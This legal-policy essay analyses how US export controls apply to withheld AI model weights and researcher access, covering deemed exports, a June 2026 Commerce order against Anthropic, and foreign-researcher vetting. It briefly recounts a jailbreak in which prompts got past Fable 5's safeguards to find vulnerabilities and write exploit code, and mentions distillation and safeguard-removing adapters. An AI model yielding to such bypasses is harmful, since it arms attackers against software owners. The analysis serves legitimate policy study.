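A developer could argue, with some basis, that training its model is fundamental research. The EAR exclusion is open to companies, AI developers employ scientists who publish, and training a new model involves a lot of research. The developer could add that it withholds the weights for public safety, and that the definition of fundamental research mentions only restrictions for "proprietary or national security reasons."

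The exclusion still doesn't cover the weights. It requires an intention to publish the particular technology, and Note 2 covers results that someone has restricted for any reason. The BIS FAQs also separate fundamental research from industrial development and production, and a model that a company sells by subscription looks very much like a product. The developer can claim the exclusion for its papers. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) reach a similar view of biological safety testing in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. They expect a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally to fall outside the exclusions.

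The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, suggests that the company could plausibly have relied on the rule for published information, which exempts widely disseminated software. This argument seems weak for weights, because many people can send prompts to a commercial model but the public can't obtain or share the file.

The strongest objection is that no list has ever controlled the weights, because this is mostly correct about the law today. The AI diffusion rule did include a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a one-trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token would exceed that threshold after about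 17 trillion tokens. But the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

An ordinary withheld model therefore presumably belongs in the residual class EAR99, and the group could probably begin work without a license. The reason would be a gap in the list rather than the research exclusion, and Commerce can close that gap quickly. According to Just Security, Anthropic's models had been under no export restriction until Commerce sent its is-informed letter in June 2026. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts that the letter covered the company's own foreign employees and gave it about 90 minutes to comply. The Harvard essay calls the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain, but the models stayed offline for 18 days before Commerce withdrew the letter.

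A letter like that could have stopped half the hypothetical group in the middle of an experiment, but it should not have restricted their findings. Under the reasoning BIS applies to the Entity List, the EAR's license requirements don't cover results that are outside the EAR. The foreign members could have kept discussing and writing up what they had already learned from the model, even after losing access to it.

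The gap in the list matters less for a template, since an access contract can name the weights as the controlled item.

### What the group could take home

The material the group receives is fairly easy to classify, but its outputs are harder because some would contain pieces of the model. The 2016 wording doesn't mention probes or activations, so a compliance office would have to reason from the general terms. For each output, the office would need to know whether the group made it, whether the group is free to publish it and intends to, and how much of the developer's material it still contains.

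The exclusion clearly covers **the paper**, because the group writes it during the research in order to publish it. All eight members can therefore work on every draft. The exclusion would not cover confidential design details that the developer supplied and the group copied into an appendix, because those details are not the group's results.

Responsible safety researchers sometimes leave material out of a paper, which complicates the exclusion. If the model explains how to produce ricin during the audit and the group removes the transcript from the paper, the group has made the decision that Note 2 describes. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the EAR control proprietary information about producing ricin, and that a model can generate new controlled information even when all its training data were public. Showing the transcript to one of the Chinese members might therefore need a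 license, although the rest of the paper remains free of the controls. A group that expects such material should agree beforehand on who will handle it.

**Analysis code** also qualifies if the group writes it and intends to release it. A more likely problem is that the code includes parts of the developer's own software. For example, a program for recording activations may contain a description of the architecture, and such parts are inputs. The group could avoid this by keeping its general methods in one package and everything specific to the withheld model in another that stays with the custodian. If the group keeps the general package private to stay ahead of rivals, it loses the exclusion for that package too, though ordinary analysis code would rarely need a license.

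**Trained probes** have a good claim to count as research results under the exclusion. If a model's activations are lists of 10,000 numbers, a simple probe is another 10,000 numbers and a threshold, or about 40 kilobytes. The group creates those numbers by training on activations, and they are of little use to anyone without the model. What they reveal about how the model represents, say, deception is the research finding itself. The claim gets weaker as the tool gets larger. An activation reader like Anthropic's consists mostly of altered withheld weights, so it would not count as a result even if the group called it a research tool.

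**A fine-tuned derivative** falls outside the exclusion even if it arises during research. A lawyer could call the group's altered model a new item, since it did not exist before the project. But almost all its content is still the developer's, and the exclusion fails because the developer won't let the group publish it.

It is less clear whether an adapter, a small add-on that stores only the changes from fine-tuning, counts as a result. For a table of 100 million weights, a typical adapter might use two narrow tables with 320,000 numbers in total, about 0.3% as many. It contains none of the original weights and does nothing without them. If the contract allows publication, an adapter that gives the model a harmless planted objective plausibly counts as a result. An adapter that removes the model's safeguards might have the same legal status, but it would be valuable to anyone who later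 stole the weights, so the developer has a reason to withhold it regardless of who made it.

**Saved activations** are the hardest to classify. They are experimental data, which the words "arises during" would ordinarily cover. But enough raw recordings can be used to reconstruct the weights, so a researcher who took them home would be taking part of the input in another form. Averages are much safer. The mean activation over 500 prompts at one point in the model is a list of 10,000 numbers, which is too few to reconstruct a table of 100 million weights.

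The regulation has no test for whether someone could reconstruct an input from a result, so in practice the exclusion's coverage would depend on the access contract. If the developer forbids publication of raw recordings, the group is not free to publish them, and the exclusion doesn't apply to them. This gives the developer a lot of power over what the exclusion covers, since a contract that treated everything computed from the weights as confidential would also remove the probes and most of the code. A narrower contract could keep raw recordings on the custodian's machines and let the group take out averages, probes and figures up to an agreed size.

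## Deciding whether giving access counts as an export

A promise to publish doesn't exempt withheld weights from export control, so the developer has to work out whether giving the invented group access would export them. That depends on what each researcher receives, which differs greatly between someone with a copy of the model on a drive, someone using a hosted machine to run experiments on it and someone typing prompts.

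No list covers the weights today, so the developer could probably share them with all eight members without a license. An is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could suddenly change that. The developer would then need to know immediately whose access counted as an export, because those people would have to stop using the weights.

### What counts as a release

Two kinds of export defined by the Bureau of Industry and Security matter here. The first is sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. It applies to everyone, so a US citizen who flies to London with the weights on a drive has exported them to Britain. The second is the deemed export, which is releasing technology or source code (a program in the form that programmers write and read) to a foreign person inside the United States. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the form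 that a computer runs and that people can't easily read.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item, visual or otherwise, reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. In the camera lab, a release occurs if a Chinese student studies the controlled manual, but not if the student walks past it on a shelf. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order cites BIS's explanation that, under the 2016 wording, neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor potential access is necessarily a release.

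Anyone who uses a password or decryption key to cause a release, to themselves or to anyone else, needs the same authorization that the release would need. BIS (2016) applies a comparable requirement to anyone who hands over the password knowing that an unauthorized release will follow. For this purpose, software includes object code. Suppose a custodian gives a foreign researcher a login that allows downloading the whole weight file. The login alone is only potential access, but the custodian can't rely on that if they know the researcher plans to download the file. A login that allows running experiments but not copying the file would be safer.

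### Whether weights are technology or code

The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, so whether it applies to weights depends on how they are classified. Nobody writes weights by hand, and they don't resemble source code, so they are either technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something, or a kind of object code.

Most of the lawyers who have written about the question lean toward treating weights as technology rather than software. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. The Harvard essay also says that access to weights is probably a release of technology. When BIS briefly put weights on the control list, it classified them as 4E091, in which the E stands for technology (a D would have meant software).

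In the rule that created 4E091, BIS also described AI models as "software programs". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule did not settle whether a whole model is technology. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it is poor evidence that the definition covers neural networks.

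One could fairly argue that weights should be treated as object code, because a computer runs them and a person who opens the file sees only numbers. If a court accepted this, the developer could give the file to all four foreign members in the United States without making a deemed export, while a written description of the architecture could still count as one. That would be odd, since the file is worth far more to a thief than the description.

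The comparison is also weak in one respect, because weights have no readable version. A compiler produces object code from source code that a programmer can read, and the law controls that source code. Treating weights as object code would therefore leave nothing for the deemed export rule to control. Classifying weights as technology seems the better reading, but no regulation now in force does so, and a developer would be unwise to build an access program on the assumption that weights are exempt.

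### Remote use and the cloud opinions

A user who prompts a hosted model never receives the weights. BIS considered a similar situation when companies began letting customers run software on remote servers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions about the rules, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. As the firm summarizes BIS's position, remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. For example, an engineer in Toronto who runs a simulation on a server in Virginia receives only the results.

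The three opinions are still on BIS's website, and the industry relies on them widely. They fit prompting well but hosted deep access less well, because of the condition about technology and source code. To record a model's activations, a researcher has to know roughly how the model is laid out and may need to read some of the developer's code. The researcher could therefore learn other controlled information about the model even if the weights stay on the server.

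The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. According to Rozenshtein, the House passed the bill in January 2026. It was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. The firm treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

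If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which items and which kinds of remote access to control. For a research program, it would matter most whether BIS treated a researcher on a monitored machine differently from an anonymous customer.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, is the only US rule that has put weights on the control list. Its classification 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it required a license to send them to any recipient in any country. BIS planned to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. The agency considered weights riskier than chips in one respect, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

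Open weights were exempt, and they also affected which closed models the rule covered. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control did not apply to a closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The threshold would have risen as open models improved. Any access program could sensibly copy this feature, because a custodian gains little by guarding a model weaker than one anybody can download.

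BIS deliberately placed no new restrictions on ordinary use of the models. It explained that by controlling where weights are stored, it could allow continued worldwide access to the models' capabilities through "structured mechanisms", including applications and APIs. The four foreign members could have kept prompting the model. A hosted research environment might also have counted as a structured mechanism, though BIS named only applications and APIs.

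The rule required a license for exports worldwide but was more lenient about deemed exports. Perkins Coie reports that the control did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organizations based in what it calls Tier 1 countries, which were the United States and 18 allies. Their nationality did not matter, so a Chinese scientist with a permanent post at the group's university would apparently have been exempt. A doctoral student on a stipend or a visiting scholar would have had a harder time qualifying, because the exemption depended on a person's job.

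BIS added no comparable exemption for research. Its three new license exceptions covered entities in allied countries, chip manufacturing and small quantities of computing power. The general exclusion for fundamental research still applied, but it would not have covered weights that a developer supplied as an input to research. But an institute in Britain might have been able to receive the weights under the exception for allied countries.

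None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice, which came only in November 2026. This delay explains why accounts from mid-2026 disagree. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump had rescinded the rule, while Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described 4E091 as unenforced, which was correct at the time.

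American researchers may also have to consider other countries' rules. In October 2026, China published draft controls on frontier weights (Announcement No. 48), so a group that wanted to study a Chinese developer's withheld model could also need to determine whether getting access would count as an export under Chinese law.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. With those prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took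 the findings to the Treasury secretary, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a license before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

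The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. A section of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and § 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly before. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world, which is much broader than the earlier practice Just Security describes, in which a letter told a chip company that it needed a license to supply particular customers in China.

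Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The government gave its reasons mostly through officials speaking to reporters. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports an official's statement that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.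 Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reports concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

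These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a bypass can be harmless in the cases people have tried and still show that a safeguard is weaker than its developer believed. But the comparison with other models seriously weakens the government's case, because the order left those models available to the same foreign users.

On June 18, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether the dangerous capability was unique to one model, what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, and whether Commerce had followed the notice process that ECRA requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They requested an answer by June 26.

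That day, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. He wrote that the company had made significant progress and that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list or to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

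Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to the company's security commitments. None of those commitments involved checking users' nationality, although the order was based on nationality.

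### The foreign evaluators and the Legion suit

The order also cut off people whose job was to find flaws in the models. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the institute was still evaluating the models when it lost access.

The exemption of June 26 helped American institutions first. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for international partners that had used Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Foreign evaluators could use Fable 5 again from July 1, like any other customer. A government institute in a closely allied country therefore waited 18 days for the public model, and the accounts of the episode mention no exemption for safety testing. An access program that depends on foreign evaluators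 would need a written exemption, since an evaluation interrupted for 18 days may not produce results before a release, when they are most useful.

The only known lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order canceled. In its complaint, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

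Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted from the court. There seems to have been no ruling since on whether giving access counts as an export, so the central legal question from June is still open.

### The arguments about access

Commerce's best argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will argue that this risk makes access equivalent to release. If enough answers can transfer much of what makes a model valuable, a developer that provides them has given away something close to the technology itself. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extracted capabilities from its models in this way, which gives the argument some support.

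The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet BIS leaves object code out of the deemed export rule. This comparison is helpful but imperfect, because BIS explicitly excluded object code and has never done the same for AI models. A simpler reply is that distillation takes a great many queries. The risk of distillation could justify limiting the number of queries or banning a customer caught doing it, but it doesn't explain why a British evaluator's first prompt would be an export.

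Rozenshtein also suggests that the replies themselves could be the controlled technology. If a model explains how to build a controlled device, the explanation may be information needed to produce it, and the user has clearly received it. This argument works for particular replies but less well for a ban on the whole model, because most replies contain nothing controlled and BIS does not treat potential access as a release. Rozenshtein concludes that a blanket ban would need proof that the developer's filters don't work, which was the point the two sides disputed.

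The government could also point out that Congress has accepted a broad definition of "export" for years. The Harvard essay acknowledges that legislators appear to have approved BIS's power to include deemed exports. That helps BIS justify a new rule about remote access, but it is less help in defending a letter that used the existing definitions, under which a release must reveal technology or source code.

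Several facts weigh against treating access as an export. BIS told cloud companies for years that remote use was not an export, and in 2025 it controlled model weights without controlling API access to the models. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited applies to particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

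Rasser summarizes two broader arguments that Legion made. The first relies on the Berman Amendment, which stops the government from using its emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". It may not help much, because Lutnick relied on ECRA instead, and the Harvard essay notes that the EAR have no such limit. The second relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic importance. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine in February 2026 to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. The second argument is probably stronger, since the order switched off products with hundreds of millions of users.

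Prompting a hosted model is probably not an export under the current rules. But that conclusion would have helped little in June, when Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. Any developer facing criminal penalties would likely do the same.

The conclusion also doesn't apply as clearly to deep access. It depends mainly on ordinary users never seeing the weights, architecture or source code, but researchers doing interpretability work may see some of all three. A court could decide that Commerce had no power over prompts without changing the legal status of hosted research.

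### What the eight researchers would receive

Only the four foreign persons in the group can receive a deemed export. A release to the British member would count as an export to Britain, a release to the Indian member as an export to India, and a release to either Chinese member as an export to China, assuming none of them has since become a citizen or permanent resident of another country.

| Form of access | What a foreign member receives | Deemed export under the ordinary rules? |
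|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Replies | Probably not, unless a reply contains controlled technology |
| Output probabilities | Replies, and clues to the model's size | Probably not of the weights |
| Hosted experiments through a limited interface | Activations, test results and trained probes | Probably not, if the outputs can't reveal the weights |
| Hosted experiments with the developer's code open to view | The same, plus source code and design details | Yes, of the code and the details |
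| Full copy | The weights | Yes, if weights are technology |

Under the theory behind the June letter, every row would be a yes.

For the hosted rows, whether access counts as an export depends on how the custodian builds the system. If members can print the weights to a screen, those who read them have received a release, like the student who studies the camera manual. If the system returns only averages and small samples of activations, the weights are closer to the manual on the shelf. Full recordings of activations are riskier because someone could use them to work out some of the weights. The cap on outgoing data that protects against theft would therefore also help the custodian comply with export law.

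Hosted fine-tuning probably belongs with the other hosted experiments. A researcher who trains the model changes many of its weights without seeing them, and the altered file stays on the custodian's machine.

The group is most likely to receive a deemed export by accident through the developer's source code. If the custodian lets all eight members read the program that runs the model so that they can attach their own tools to it, the four foreign members have received source code, even if nobody looks at a weight. The custodian could avoid this by offering an interface that accepts requests such as "record the activations at layer 40" and hides the code. Some new methods won't fit such an interface, so the group would need a way to request additions.

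Showing the code only to the four US persons (the citizens and the permanent resident) would be legally simple but awkward in practice. Because a release can happen in conversation, they could not explain the code to their colleagues at the weekly meeting, though they could still discuss any experimental findings that qualified for the research exclusion. In a group of eight, someone would sooner or later describe the architecture while answering a question about why a tool had failed.

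Downloading data from abroad can also be an export, whatever the user's nationality, because the data leave the United States. This applies to the Indian member who downloads a set of activations in Delhi and to a US citizen who does the same at a conference in London. The simplest precaution is to allow logins only from within the United States.

If Commerce sent the developer an order like the June letter, all of these exports would immediately need a license. The developer could respond more precisely than Anthropic did because it would already know the nationalities of the eight named researchers. Four could keep working, while the other four would have to stop until Commerce licensed their access.

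An exemption like the one of June 26 would help university researchers only if their university was on the list and they counted as its employees. A salaried postdoctoral researcher would probably count as an employee. A doctoral student on a fellowship might have to wait while the university's lawyers worked out whether a stipend made the student one.

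## Deciding which people may have access

An order like the June letter would split the hypothetical group of eight in half without anyone checking whether any of them was likely to steal the model. Export control sorts people by citizenship and immigration status, which are easy to look up. The main alternative is to examine each person's ties and conduct, which takes longer but can also cover US citizens.

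### How the deemed export rule sorts people

The deemed export rule covers only foreign persons and classifies each by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British, even while working in the United States. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

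A person's past jobs usually don't affect whether a company needs a license to release technology to them. BIS gives the example of an Indian engineer who once worked for an Indian organization on the Entity List. A US company that hires the engineer needs a license only for technology that would need one for India. But if the engineer is on sabbatical from the listed organization, BIS treats a release to the engineer as a release to that employer, and the license requirement can cover any technology subject to the EAR. Even today, the invented group might need a license for weights that are not on any control list if one of its Chinese members were on leave from a university on the Entity List.

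In 2004, the Commerce Department's inspector general wanted BIS to consider country of birth as well. BIS asked for public comments on this and another proposed change, received 311, and withdrew both in 2006. It reasoned that a person's declared affiliation matters more than their country of birth.

The deemed export rule's largest gap is that it ignores US citizens. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), a report the Commerce secretary commissioned, observed that most export violations the committee knew of involved US citizens. A custodian who checked only foreign persons would therefore miss a large part of the problem. This doesn't show that citizens are riskier, since they presumably make up most of the people who handle controlled goods. The committee also pointed out that someone can become a US citizen, learn controlled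 technology and move back to their country of birth without coming under the rule.

### The deemed export license in practice

BIS expects a deemed export application to include the person's passport, visa and résumé, along with a letter explaining which technology the employer will release, where, and whether something comparable is available abroad. According to the advisory committee, applicants should also describe the person's ties to the United States and to their home country, such as close family or a bank account. The license process therefore considers individual ties, but only for people who already need a license because of their nationality.

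The Defense and State Departments review every application, and the Energy Department reviews some. The FBI checks the person's name against its database, and the CIA supplies any relevant intelligence. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* sets out the legal timetable. BIS has nine days for its first review, the other agencies have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days. The time an applicant takes to answer questions doesn't count toward these limits.

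The committee published six years of figures:

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Average processing days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 87 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 62 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 42 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 40 |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 40 |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | 40 |

BIS returned most of the remaining applications without a decision, often because they were incomplete or the applicant didn't need a license. It rejected only 24 in five years. Three companies filed 54% of the applications in 2006, which suggests that many employers didn't know about the rule or had found ways to avoid needing licenses.

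Chinese nationals were the largest group covered by deemed export licenses in at least some years. In fiscal year 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 777 licenses for China. About 310 (40%) of them were for deemed exports, roughly half of all the deemed export licenses it approved that year. Refusals were still rare in 2020, when BIS denied three of 482 licenses to release technology to Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

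An applicant today would probably wait longer than in 2007. For export licenses of all kinds, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days in 2025, and the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) gives 38 days for 2023. Shepardson reported for Reuters that applications involving China took about 77 days in fiscal year 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications. If the invented group had six months with the model, a 77-day wait would use up more than 40% of its Chinese members' time.

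Reviewers refuse few applications, but most licenses come with conditions. One sample license in the committee's report lets the employer release only the minimum the foreign person needs for the job. It bars the release of "neural network technology" and of technology for chips with features smaller than 13 nanometers. The employer has to write a control plan and keep track of the person's visa status, and the person has to certify in writing that they understand the conditions. The license lasts two years.

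An access contract could use conditions like these for everyone. For example, it could let a researcher record activations but require a new application before they fine-tune the model.

### What the 2007 committee proposed

Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, chaired the advisory committee, whose members came from universities, industry and government. The committee called the criteria for judging foreign nationals superficial. It gave the example of two British citizens born in Iran, whom the deemed export rule treats identically even though one moved to Britain shortly after birth and the other grew up in Iran and only recently became British.

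The committee wanted reviewers to consider a person's present citizenship alongside other facts, including their country of birth, every country they had lived in, and their past and present activities. Under its seven-step process, the government would first assess the person's probable loyalty, and the person would pass this step automatically if the government didn't answer within 30 days. Later steps would confine controls to the few technologies with major military importance, which the committee described as building "high walls" around "small fields".

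It also proposed a category of "Trusted Entities". A company or university that trained its staff, reported violations and passed an annual audit could decide for itself which of its people received controlled information. This is close to what a university would need to run a weights program without asking the government about every new doctoral student.

Business groups liked controlling less but objected to the loyalty assessment. The National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE critical of advisory committee report on deemed exports* quotes their objection that the assessment would amount to processing Top Secret clearances for thousands of foreign nationals. This objection is strong against a rule that covers telecommunications, electronics and computing across the economy, but much weaker against a program that admits a few dozen people to one model.

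According to Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finished its internal review in February 2008 and began consulting other agencies. The central recommendation was not adopted. BIS's published text of the rule in August 2026 still uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

### Judging people by their ties and conduct

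Both sets of export rules already include a different test, but it applies to organizations outside the United States. Section 126.18 of the ITAR lets an approved foreign organization share US military technology with certain employees from other countries. The organization can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employees for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern.

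BIS adopted a similar test as guidance in October 2013 and made it a regulation in 2016, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*. The countries of concern are those under a US arms embargo, including China and Iran. Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* counts the following as substantive contacts:

- regular travel to such a country, or a home there
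- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
- a salary or other continuing payments from there
- continued demonstrated allegiance to the country
- any other conduct that indicates a risk of diversion

The regulation states that nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access", but presumes that an employee with substantive contacts is a risk unless BIS decides otherwise. The employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the organization must keep its screening records for at least five years.

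The odd result is that a London laboratory authorized to have a controlled technology may be able to share it with a Chinese employee after screening them, while a Boston university would need a license to share it with the same person.

A strict reviewer could also presume under this test that nearly every Chinese researcher is a risk, because anyone who phones their parents in Shanghai has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The test is much better than a nationality rule only if reviewers can distinguish ordinary family contact from a salary paid by a military university.

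In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026), Khawam and Schnabel propose adapting this test for AI companies and making it stricter as access gets more sensitive. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists. People who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities would have their substantive contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a process closer to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and attention to foreign influence and money problems.

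This proposal seems a better fit for withheld weights than the deemed export rule or the committee's plan, because it concentrates effort on the people who could do the most damage. It is about foreign employees, but a custodian of weights should apply it to US citizens too, because debt and foreign payments can also give them a reason to steal.

One limit Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge is that many AI companies are in California, where an employer that orders an investigative report on someone must disclose what it will cover, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody wants to show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.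 A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help agencies may give AI companies.

A recommendation without reasons would be hard to challenge, and a developer could use one to keep out a researcher who had criticized the company. An access program would need someone outside the company who could see the reasons and hear an appeal.

Vetting also doesn't remove a license requirement. License exceptions cover some releases to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The ITAR are stricter, with a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. Because a model might produce military technical data without warning, Khawam and Schnabel expect that companies would have to keep Chinese employees out of some tests designed to bring out weapons knowledge. The hypothetical group could still let its Chinese members search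 for hidden objectives, but it should assign any weapons-related testing to others.

### The case for stricter exclusion

Supporters of a stricter rule can point out that vetting only covers a person's situation at the time of the check. A researcher may be honest when the project begins but come under pressure a year later, perhaps because a foreign government threatens their relatives. American investigators also can do little to verify records in China. If a wrongly approved researcher leaked the weights, the leak could be permanent.

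A federal audit gives some support to the worry about releases that nobody reviews. In October 2022, BIS and other agencies exempted certain deemed exports from new controls on advanced chips, so companies could release the technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a license. Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) warned that the exemption could pose a significant risk. The same audit found no improper approvals among 76 licenses it sampled for exports to China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China report says*. The inspector general was therefore concerned about releases that escaped review, and graded vetting would put those under review too.

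The main drawback of excluding people is the loss of researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. They also cite MacroPolo's tracker, in which 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

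Neither figure is a count of foreign persons in the legal sense, since many of these researchers now have green cards or US citizenship. This is also a problem for exclusion, because the deemed export rule stops applying to Chinese citizens once they become permanent residents, even though their relatives are still in China and any pressure on them is unchanged. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83% of Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023.

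Simon argues that excluding people by nationality shrinks American research capacity and speeds up China's efforts to build its own, though he accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields. His argument is stronger against an industry-wide ban than against exclusion from a single project. Two Chinese researchers barred from working on one withheld model probably won't leave the country, but excluding them may leave their group without the people who know how to build its tools.

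Suppose a hypothetical research group has four US persons and four foreign members, and each foreign member is three times as likely as each US person to try to copy the weights. Excluding the foreign members would prevent 75% of the expected attempts. Hosted access that blocks 90% of attempts would stop more thefts and keep all eight people. Combining the two would raise the share of thefts prevented from 90% to 97.5%. Whether that gain is worth losing half the group depends mostly on how well the hosting works.

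### The British and Australian schemes

Britain relies more on checks before people arrive. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign researchers and postgraduate students need a certificate before they can get a visa to work in sensitive subjects, including artificial intelligence. Officials consider whether the knowledge could help a program to develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. Citizens of the United States, EU countries and several other allies are exempt.

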